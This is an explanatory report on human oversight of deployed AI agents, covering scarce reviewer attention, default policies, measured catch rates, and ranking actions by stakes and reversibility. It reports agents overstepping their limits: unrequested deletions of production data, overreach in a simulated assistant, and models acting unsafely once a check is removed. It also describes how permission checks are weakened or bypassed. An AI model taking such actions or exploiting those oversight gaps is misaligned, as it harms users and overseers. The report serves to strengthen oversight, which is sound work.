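# Overseeing deployed AI agents with limited attention, and choosing what they do when nobody is watching

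## What overseeing a deployed agent involves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking steps on its own. It opens files, runs commands, fills in forms and sends messages, reads what comes back, and picks the next step. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes an agent, which pursues a goal, from an ordinary process, which executes a program. Programmers decide what a conventional program will do before anyone runs it, so somebody can inspect it in advance. An agent works out its plan while it runs, so nobody can inspect that plan beforehand. A company can still learn a good deal about an agent by testing it before release, but it cannot learn what the agent will do on each later task, so somebody has to monitor the agent in use.

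Suppose the office manager of a small wholesaler asks an agent to clear the month's supplier invoices. Over the next four hours, the agent reads the mailbox, matches invoices to orders, corrects entries in the accounts, writes to two suppliers about wrong totals and prepares a batch of payments. An *action* is a step, taken or only proposed, that affects something outside the agent's own reasoning, such as changing an entry or sending a payment. Much of what the agent produces, such as notes, comparisons and discarded drafts, doesn't count as an action. The office manager is the *overseer*, the person who is responsible for checking the agent's conduct and can stop or correct it.

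The agent's actions vary widely in their *stakes*, meaning how much the company would lose if an action turned out to be harmful, taking into account how hard it is to undo. A wrong ledger entry takes a minute to fix, but a payment to a fraudster's account may never be recovered. The harm can start with a plain mistake or with a forged invoice that misled the agent, and the company's loss is about the same either way. Foster also separates capability from authority. An agent with the password to the bank account can pay anyone, but it may be permitted to pay only certain people for certain purposes. Much of oversight consists of keeping the agent from doing things it can do but isn't permitted to do.

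### Before, during and after

The manager can approve an action beforehand. For example, the agent prepares a payment but doesn't send it until she agrees. She can also watch the agent work, opening its window from time to time, or leave it alone and read the log in the evening. A *review* is a human's examination of one action, before or after the agent carries it out. A *look* is one inspection of a running agent that has made no request. An *escalation* occurs when the agent, or the software around it, passes an action or a question to the manager instead of settling it automatically.

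Requiring approval beforehand guarantees that a person has the chance to stop an action, but it makes the agent wait. Watching the agent work doesn't delay it, but how much this helps depends on when the overseer happens to look. Foster points out that a continuously operating agent acts between human observations, so by the time someone notices a problem, the agent may have made the choices behind it long ago, with nobody watching. Review afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm it uncovers, but it can limit the damage if the action is reversible, and it can stop the same mistake from happening again.

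*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In its medical example, a radiologist exercises real-time oversight by correcting an error in one patient's AI-written report, while a designer exercises systemic oversight by following the system's performance over many cases and eventually retraining it. The wholesaler's manager can use the evening log for both. She may reverse a single payment, or she may notice that the agent misreads every invoice in a foreign currency and change its instructions.

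### Noticing a problem and being able to act on it

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Monitoring achieves nothing without intervention, and they argue that to intervene, an overseer needs understanding to recognise that action is necessary and control to carry it out.

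An overseer can lack either control over the agent or an understanding of what it is doing. A manager may see a wrong payment leaving but be unable to stop it, because her only button closes the agent's window while the bank goes on processing the batch. Speed makes this kind of failure more common, since a command that deletes a folder can finish before a person has read the folder's name. Even with a working "reject" button, she may let a payment go to the wrong account if she is shown a supplier's new bank details and has no way of telling whether they are genuine.

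Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A company can appoint an overseer in an afternoon, but equipping that person to prevent harm is much harder. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so creates an illusion of control. A better measure of oversight is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. It counts a problem she missed and a problem she saw but could not stop as the same failure, and it also falls when people approve by habit.

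### Why attention is the scarce input

Foster observes that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. Supervision becomes difficult well before that point, because an agent can take seconds to complete a step that a person needs minutes to check, and the person is often running several agents at once.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% reached five or more at once during one week in June 2026. Johnston and colleagues present these staff as a view of where use may be heading, not as typical. About two-thirds of outside users ran no agents in parallel that week, so overseeing a team of agents was still the exception. Agents were also working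 on their own for longer stretches, at least in the case of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions.

Some people could not even read everything their agents write. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the hours worked by interactive agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The reading time varies widely by department. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on that study, highlights its finding that at 250 words a minute, a person would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output in marketing and communications, and 424 hours in engineering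 and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures overstate the burden in one sense, because nobody would want to read all of it. But reading takes less effort than the rest of checking, which is working out whether the output is right.

The load is lighter outside the AI companies, but still substantial. *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't*, a survey by Glean, which sells workplace AI, estimated that workers spend 6.4 hours a week supplying AI with context, checking its output and fixing its errors, compared with 11 hours saved.

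The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the general problem in 1971. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and a need to allocate that attention efficiently. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) quote this passage in *The Economics of Attention* and define attention as the selective allocation of a scarce, rivalrous mental resource. A resource is rivalrous if using it for one thing leaves less for others, so a minute spent on one invoice is not available for another.

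*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of two coding agents competing for the attention of the person they work for. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused, and whichever question the person answers first, the other agent waits. In the paper's model, the person is available only some of the time.

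The requests also aren't sorted by urgency. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared them to a juice box that needs opening and a bleeding finger, both announced with the same alarm. An overseer therefore has to spend some of her attention working out which requests need it.

Several agents may be harder to follow than one agent producing the same amount. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe a 1957 experiment by Fairbanks, Guttman and Miron in which people heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, and could follow only one. When the experimenters played a single passage at double speed, listeners had little trouble. The limit seemed to depend more on the number of separate streams than on the total rate of information. This result is only suggestive for oversight, because a person reading agents' logs can go back and reread them. Still, it is a reason to be careful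 about measuring attention only in minutes. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz say that attention is a bundle of distinct capacities, and that treating it as a single resource is a simplification that is useful in most economic problems.

### What settles everything else

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz point out that most of what competes for attention never gets any. They therefore object to calling attention a bottleneck, since everything in a bottle eventually gets through the neck. This matters for an overseer because if she has time to decide only a fifth of the agent's actions, something other than her judgment settles the rest.

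The *default policy* is the rule that determines what happens to an action when no human decides. The three simplest defaults are *proceed* (carry the action out), *hold* (keep it waiting for a human) and *cancel* (drop it). Every arrangement has a default, even if nobody remembers choosing it. If the wholesaler's software requires approval for payments and the manager goes to lunch, the payments wait for her, so the default is hold. If she instead checks on the agent from time to time or reads the log in the evening, everything it does between checks goes ahead, so the default is proceed. Some systems add a *fallback*, a second default that takes over when the usual procedure fails, for instance by cancelling a payment after a day without an answer. The manager may never have considered any of this, in which case the software's factory settings determine what happens.

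Each default has a drawback. Proceed lets harmful actions through, hold delays harmless ones, and cancel throws away useful work. The delays from hold add up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the Anthropic study in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, writes that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Which default suits an action depends on the stakes, how much a delay matters, and how people behave. If an overseer clicks "approve" without reading, hold lets harmful actions through just as proceed does.

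### The wholesaler in numbers

Suppose the wholesaler has grown, and its agents together propose 1,000 actions a day. Most are routine, such as corrections to the accounts. Some have moderate stakes, such as a message that commits the company to an order. A few, such as large payments, are high-stakes. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Routine | Middling | High-stakes | All |
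|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed per day | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | |
| Loss if it is harmful | $200 | $2,000 | $50,000 | |
| Value if it is harmless | $5 | $30 | $400 | |
| Time to review one action | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | |
| Cost of delay, per action | not counted | $2 an hour | $20 an hour | |
| Time to review them all | 900 minutes | 360 minutes | 120 minutes | 1,380 minutes |
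| Expected loss per day without review | $180 | $1,800 | $10,000 | $11,980 |

One overseer has 240 minutes a day for checking, and each minute of her time costs the company $1.50. A careful review catches 80% of problems.

The *expected loss* from an action is the chance that it is harmful multiplied by the loss if it is. A routine action has an expected loss of 0.1% of $200, or 20 cents, so the 900 routine actions each day have a total expected loss of $180. The expected loss is $20 for a middling action and $1,000 for a high-stakes one. If nobody reviews anything and every action goes ahead, the company loses an average of $11,980 a day across the three classes.

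Almost no day's loss is close to the average. If the risks are independent, none of the ten high-stakes actions is harmful on about 82 days in 100, and the company loses little or nothing. On the other days it loses $50,000 or more. An overseer who judged the agents by an ordinary week could easily conclude that they needed no checking, especially since the table implies that only about two of the thousand actions each day are harmful.

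Reviewing everything would take 23 hours (1,380 minutes), and the overseer has four. Even with the other 19 hours, careful review would miss one harmful action in five, leaving an expected loss of $2,396 a day. Letting the agents proceed without any review would be worse. The harmful actions would cost about $890 a day more than the roughly $11,090 the harmless ones would bring in, so the company would lose money. The overseer's four hours cost $360 a day, and the company's profit from its agents depends on which actions she reviews and on the default for those she doesn't.

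## How closely people actually check their agents

The wholesaler's figures assume that a careful review catches 80% of problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which people caught far fewer. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. While working, the testers answered permission prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse the agent's next action. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

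The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. An *automated reviewer*, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through.

People also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who approve everything at a glance get there sooner than those who read each prompt.

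With more than a thousand sessions, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubt is about the setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and people have little reason to protect a machine that holds nothing of theirs. Someone guarding her own company's accounts might do much better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which would tend to make people more careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product.

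The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automated review. However, users largely chose their own mode and flagged sessions aren't typical, so review quality may not explain the whole gap.

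### Approvals and standing permissions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't by itself show that they are careless. At the wholesaler, only about two of the thousand daily actions are harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve about 99.8% of them. Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one requires knowing which actions were harmful, as the researchers did in the tester study.

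The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more revealing. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain system commands without asking. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A rule that lets the agent run anything in the programming language Python, for example, permits almost everything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Anthropic puts rules of this kind at 43%, and rules that openly allow any command at 5%. It also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users had changed their default policy from hold to proceed, so a reviewer's catch rate doesn't apply to the actions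 that skip review.

People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

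That is plausible, and it may even be better than clicking through prompts. But the interruption rate measures how often people step in, and someone who steps in often can still miss the one command that matters. The comparison is also partly between different people, because those who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

### Direction or stakes

The users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan mostly settles what the agent will do and how, which is different from how much is at stake. A plan for a new sales report can be quite wrong and waste only ten minutes, while a sensible plan for tidying a server can include a command that erases the backups. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people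 save their attention for what matters most.

Other data from Anthropic suggest that people do give much of their attention to direction. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Running a dangerous command is usually an execution decision. In the February study, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A model classified the reasons for interrupting, and preventing harm was not among the five most common.

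Developers say they check requests more carefully when more is at stake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check a request more carefully if the agent wants to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

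*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives partial support from an experiment with people outside the software industry. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action, and they blocked an average of 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

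Their refusals followed the stakes only roughly. Twenty-seven of the 34 people refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while only four refused an unrequested call to the airport, which could do little harm. But 12 approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, the same number that approved $12 of travel insurance, even though the deletion could not be undone. People seem to respond to stakes when the request makes them obvious, and to overlook them when the consequences take a moment to work out.

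Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers while spending about eight seconds on each decision. The task helped them, because they faced only 18 prompts, each written in plain language and including the recipient or amount, and had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. Most of the overreach was also milder than a dangerous command, so the two catch rates don't measure quite the same thing.

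Two other groups in the experiment help show what better prompts can achieve. In one, a model decided eight of the actions itself and sent people only ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so a shorter queue did not make them stricter. People in the other group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the assistant asked them about, a higher rate than in either of the other groups. Wanting to make a decision oneself evidently doesn't guarantee examining it closely.

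### Feeling careful and being careful

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's code when they try. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that those checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

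The study measured three things that people often confuse. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people believe they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they do to check, such as reading the code or running their own test. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect. The first two were common. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but they fixed the defect in only 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

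Many of the checks could not have found the error. In one task, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its work would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect, but in five cases the participant had the evidence on the screen and did not realise what it meant.

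Skill in the subject mattered more than practice with agents. People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, although the groups were small, with seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on those where they failed. A larger share of the time in successful attempts passed without typing, and participants may have been reading or thinking then. A company that judged its reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore rank them inaccurately.

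After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success with silent defects rose from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second, while their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen people's attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues consider this only suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people. The 39% success rate also depends on which defects the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

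### The shortcuts developers describe

Interviews help explain why competent people check their agents so little. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into setting limits for agents beforehand, planning with them, and reviewing the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, possibly because its tasks were small and quickly finished. Agents now run for longer, so the same habit leaves more time for something to go wrong unnoticed.

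When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This makes the high rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because a person may examine a plan closely and then approve the commands meant to carry it out without checking them. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was right, though code with a silent defect can pass tests too. They also skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked odd. Several trusted the agent when the work was in an area they didn't know, so they checked least in the areas where they were least able to spot a mistake.

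Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as a necessary response to more work than anyone could inspect in full. Some developers sensibly varied them to suit the task. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The survey by Salerno and colleagues shows how many people admit to such habits. Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior. Given the results on confidence, the 47.7% is best read as the share who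 believe they check carefully.

### Three older findings

Psychologists had documented most of this long before anyone supervised an AI agent. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, a well-established result called the *vigilance decrement*. Researchers have found it in people monitoring semi-automated trains and industrial processes, and in people watching computer networks for intruders. It applies most directly to someone watching an agent run. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in the classic experiments appears only briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays in view, so the decline over 50 prompts probably owes more to habituation, the fading of attention to a repeated message. Studies of security warnings also report habituation.

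In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment on what they called automation-induced complacency, with aircraft cockpits in mind. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied.

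That last condition rarely holds for people who use agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user is trying to get her own work done while also authorising the agent's steps and judging its results. They also warn that people who delegate a skill gradually lose it, along with the ability to spot mistakes. The gap between advanced programmers and beginners in the silent-defect study suggests how much that loss could matter.

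Complacency can also make a better agent harder to oversee. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes this point from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Suppose an agent used to propose 100 harmful actions a year and now proposes 50. If the overseer's catch rate also falls, from 80% to 40%, the number of harmful actions that get through rises from 20 to 30. Nobody has shown that catch rates fall this steeply as agents improve, but an organisation that relaxes its checks after a year with few incidents is assuming that they don't.

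The third finding is that people miss things because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues began studying this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates in real work as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer and baggage screening at well below 1%. Harmful actions at the wholesaler are in the same range, at 0.2% of the total.

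*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, as targets become rare, people become less willing to report one, decide faster that nothing is there, and look at fewer of the objects in each image. Looking at fewer objects may matter less for a one-line command than for a crowded suitcase. The other two effects carry over easily to reviewing an agent's requests, since a reviewer who has seen 200 harmless ones has learned that "approve" is almost always the right answer.

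Telling people what is at stake helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce missed targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

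Rarity may also explain some of the difference between the newer experiments' results. Anthropic's testers each had one dangerous command in a whole session, and they stopped 13.6% of these commands. Yan's participants encountered overreach in seven of 18 actions, the programmers encountered flawed code in four of six tasks, and both groups caught a far larger share of the problems. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but harmful actions by deployed agents are rare, so overseeing them is much more like Anthropic's experiment than the other two.

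### Before anyone has measured

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers should assume that they miss most harmful actions. A reasonable starting estimate is that people who approve prompts in the middle of other work catch 10 to 15% of harmful actions, and about 5% late in a long session. Judging by the two smaller experiments, reviewers with few items to check, plain descriptions and enough time might catch 40 to 60%. The wholesaler's 80% is close to the highest catch rates for any single item, which were 79% for the public post about travelling and 75% for the easiest silent defect. A company may reach 80%, but should not plan on it until a test with planted errors has confirmed it. Reviewers' confidence, their experience with agents and a long record without incidents are poor substitutes for such a test.

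If the wholesaler's overseer had a catch rate of 13.6% instead of the assumed 80%, reviewing all thousand actions would leave an expected loss of about $10,350 a day instead of $2,396. Reviewing a middling action would no longer be worthwhile, because it costs $6 of her time and would prevent an average loss of only $2.72, down from $16. She should still review high-stakes actions, since each review would prevent an average loss of $136 for $18 of her time.

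These calculations are based on the full four or 12 minutes of review time, but the reviewer probably spends less. If the manager takes only a few seconds to review each large payment, the company's easiest improvement may be to have her use the time it has already set aside.

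## Ranking actions by what is at stake

Giving every large payment its full 12 minutes helps only if large payments deserve the attention. In the wholesaler's table, the day's thousand actions are already sorted into routine, middling and high-stakes. To sort them well, the company has to separate four quantities that people tend to lump together as "risk": the size of the loss if the action turns out to be harmful, the probability of that harm, its reversibility (how much of the damage the company could undo, and at what cost), and how much a review would change the outcome. The last depends on whether the reviewer could recognise the problem and still stop it.

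Stakes already take in both size and reversibility, so the saving from a review is the expected loss multiplied by the catch rate:

loss prevented by a review = probability of harm × loss the company could not recover × catch rate

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, a model scored 998,481 tool calls, each a single request by an agent to use a program or service, for "risk" from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. Though called "risk", the score therefore measures the size of the possible loss and leaves out its probability. For example, moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, and an agent would get the same score whether it had never dropped a container or dropped one in three.

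### High stakes with little to gain from a review

Suppose all the harm in the wholesaler's high-stakes class came from forged letters announcing a supplier's new bank details. Each payment in that class has an expected loss of $1,000. The approval screen shows the overseer the amount, the supplier's name and the account number from the letter, and everything looks right. If she catches one such forgery in 100, a review prevents $10 of expected loss and costs $18 of her time. A message committing the company to an order has an expected loss of $20, but she can compare it with the stock in the warehouse. If her catch rate is 80%, reviewing the message prevents $16 of expected loss and costs $6 of her time. Reviewing the message is therefore a better use of her attention, although the payment's stakes are 25 times higher.

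Overseers often face requests they can't judge. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), one problem OpenAI saw with manual approval was that users approved commands without fully understanding the consequences. Instead of skipping the review, an overseer can look for a better way to check the request. If she phones the supplier on a number already on file, her catch rate for forged bank details could go from almost nothing to very high, which would put the payment back at the top of the list of actions to review.

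A review can also come too late. Suppose the evening log shows that the agent emailed the full customer list to a stranger at ten in the morning. Later in the log is an order that the company can cancel until midnight. The leak is by far the larger loss, but the overseer can't undo it. She needs to know about it so that she can warn customers, but the order should come first because it can still be cancelled tonight.

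### Scales for severity and reversibility

Anthropic used a harm scale from 0 to 10 when it compared manual approval with automated review. A 10 is company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of the source code. A 7 is damage to a system in live use, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the agent's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Anthropic used a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because deleting a database does serious harm only if somebody wanted to keep it.

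Anchor examples like these make a scale much easier to apply, and a company can write its own in an afternoon. But this scale combines the size of the harm with how hard it is to reverse, so it gives little help with actions that rate high on one and low on the other. For example, sending $5 to the wrong person may be impossible to undo but hardly matters, while taking a shop's website down for an hour is expensive even though anyone can restart it.

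A 10 is also worse than a 7 by an unstated amount, so multiplying the score by a probability isn't meaningful. Someone has to assign penalties to the classes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns 50 points to letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 to letting through one that needed approval, and 1 to bothering a human with a safe action. With those penalties, the paper's automated guard got the lowest total penalty by sending almost everything to a human. Turan chose the penalties and points out that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

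*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action based on reversibility alone, each with a suggested default. The last column gives examples from the wholesaler.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Proceed | Reading an invoice |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Proceed, then notify | Correcting a ledger entry |
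| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Placing an order that the company can cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside body or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Making a payment that only the bank can recall |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never without a human's authorisation | Sending the customer list to a stranger |

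An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An "undo" button doesn't guarantee any of these. Recovery also gets harder with time. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the edits a colleague had made since the copy was saved.

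The defaults would be unworkable on their own. The scheme puts any message to an outsider in R4, so the overseer would have to authorise every reminder to a supplier. Waghmare and Sufi say reversibility should be considered alongside severity, not replace it. A company can do that by exempting irreversible actions from authorisation when their worst outcome is trivial.

Neither scale covers the probability of failure. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* comes closer by considering what the agent's design allows it to do, in addition to stakes and reversibility. An agent that remembers earlier sessions and chooses its own tools has more ways to fail than one that follows a fixed procedure, and its failures are harder to notice.

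### Ranking by tool or by effect

Ranking actions by the tool the agent uses takes the least effort. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes five levels, from tools that only read to tools that could cause large-scale harm. Three language models label each tool from its name and description, and a human steps in if their labels differ by two levels or more. The company labels each tool once, so nobody has to judge anything while an agent waits.

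But the same tool can do very different things. Programmers use a command called "git push" to copy code from their machine to a shared store. Anthropic points out that pushing code to the team's private store is routine, while pushing the same code to a public one is a leak. Its automated reviewer therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. If a command could discard unsaved changes, the reviewer first checks what would be lost.

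Even closing a browser tab has no fixed class, because whether unsaved text can be recovered depends on the browser and the editor. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi compared rankings based on tool makers' hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", with rankings based on their own labels of each tool's effect. The rankings differed for 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of these the difference decided whether the agent had to ask. The hints would have let 20 of those 61 tools run when the effect-based labels would have stopped them, and the reverse was true for the other 41. The effect-based labels are themselves drafts, so these figures don't show which method was right.

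Having the agent judge the context instead may be unreliable, even though the agent knows what it is doing. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by changing one feature of a situation at a time, such as how many people an action affects, how vulnerable they are, or what else depends on the system. Following an instruction to shut down a computer at midnight might lose someone's unsaved work if a video editor is open, but could kill someone if the machine runs an intensive-care monitor. The models often failed to adjust to such changes. When the researchers removed a check that would have intercepted the action, the models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely.

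A sensible compromise is to rank each tool by the worst thing it can do, and lower that ranking only for narrow, recognisable uses. The wholesaler could treat email as high-stakes by default, but as routine if the recipient is a colleague, and as middling if the recipient is a known supplier and there is no attachment. Waghmare and Sufi's software works this way and treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible.

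### How far reviewers agree

Ranking by effect calls for judgment, and people's judgments differ. Turan, whose paper also simulates a reviewer who tires, had three reviewers label 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures how far several reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

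A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three people decided whether to accept 1,147 invented records of agents at work into a test set, and any two of them agreed 80.76% of the time. Because they accepted most of the records, random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about 58% of the time. The reviewers therefore gained about 23 of the 42 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.54.

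Turan's three reviewers were all language models, one told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly rule-bound. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. Turan also lowered agreement by deliberately picking hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions and 23 disguised or hostile ones.

Using models instead of people may also have hidden some disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that models disagree less than people do on safety questions, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that simulated personas depend heavily on the prompt and the model. The 0.52 is therefore not an estimate of agreement among human reviewers, which could be higher or lower.

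Human reviewers have agreed more closely on more ordinary material. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals rated 198 outputs of phone-using agents, 40 of them borderline cases, and their agreement, measured by kappa, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.85. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), human annotators rated the risk of tool calls on a four-point scale and gave the same score 91.5% of the time, although raw agreement can be high simply because most calls are harmless.

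Models probably disagree about the same cases that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided humans. A company could use disagreement among models to find its ambiguous actions cheaply, then have two of its own staff classify those actions separately. Each action they classify differently should become a new anchor example, with the answer they then agree on written next to it.

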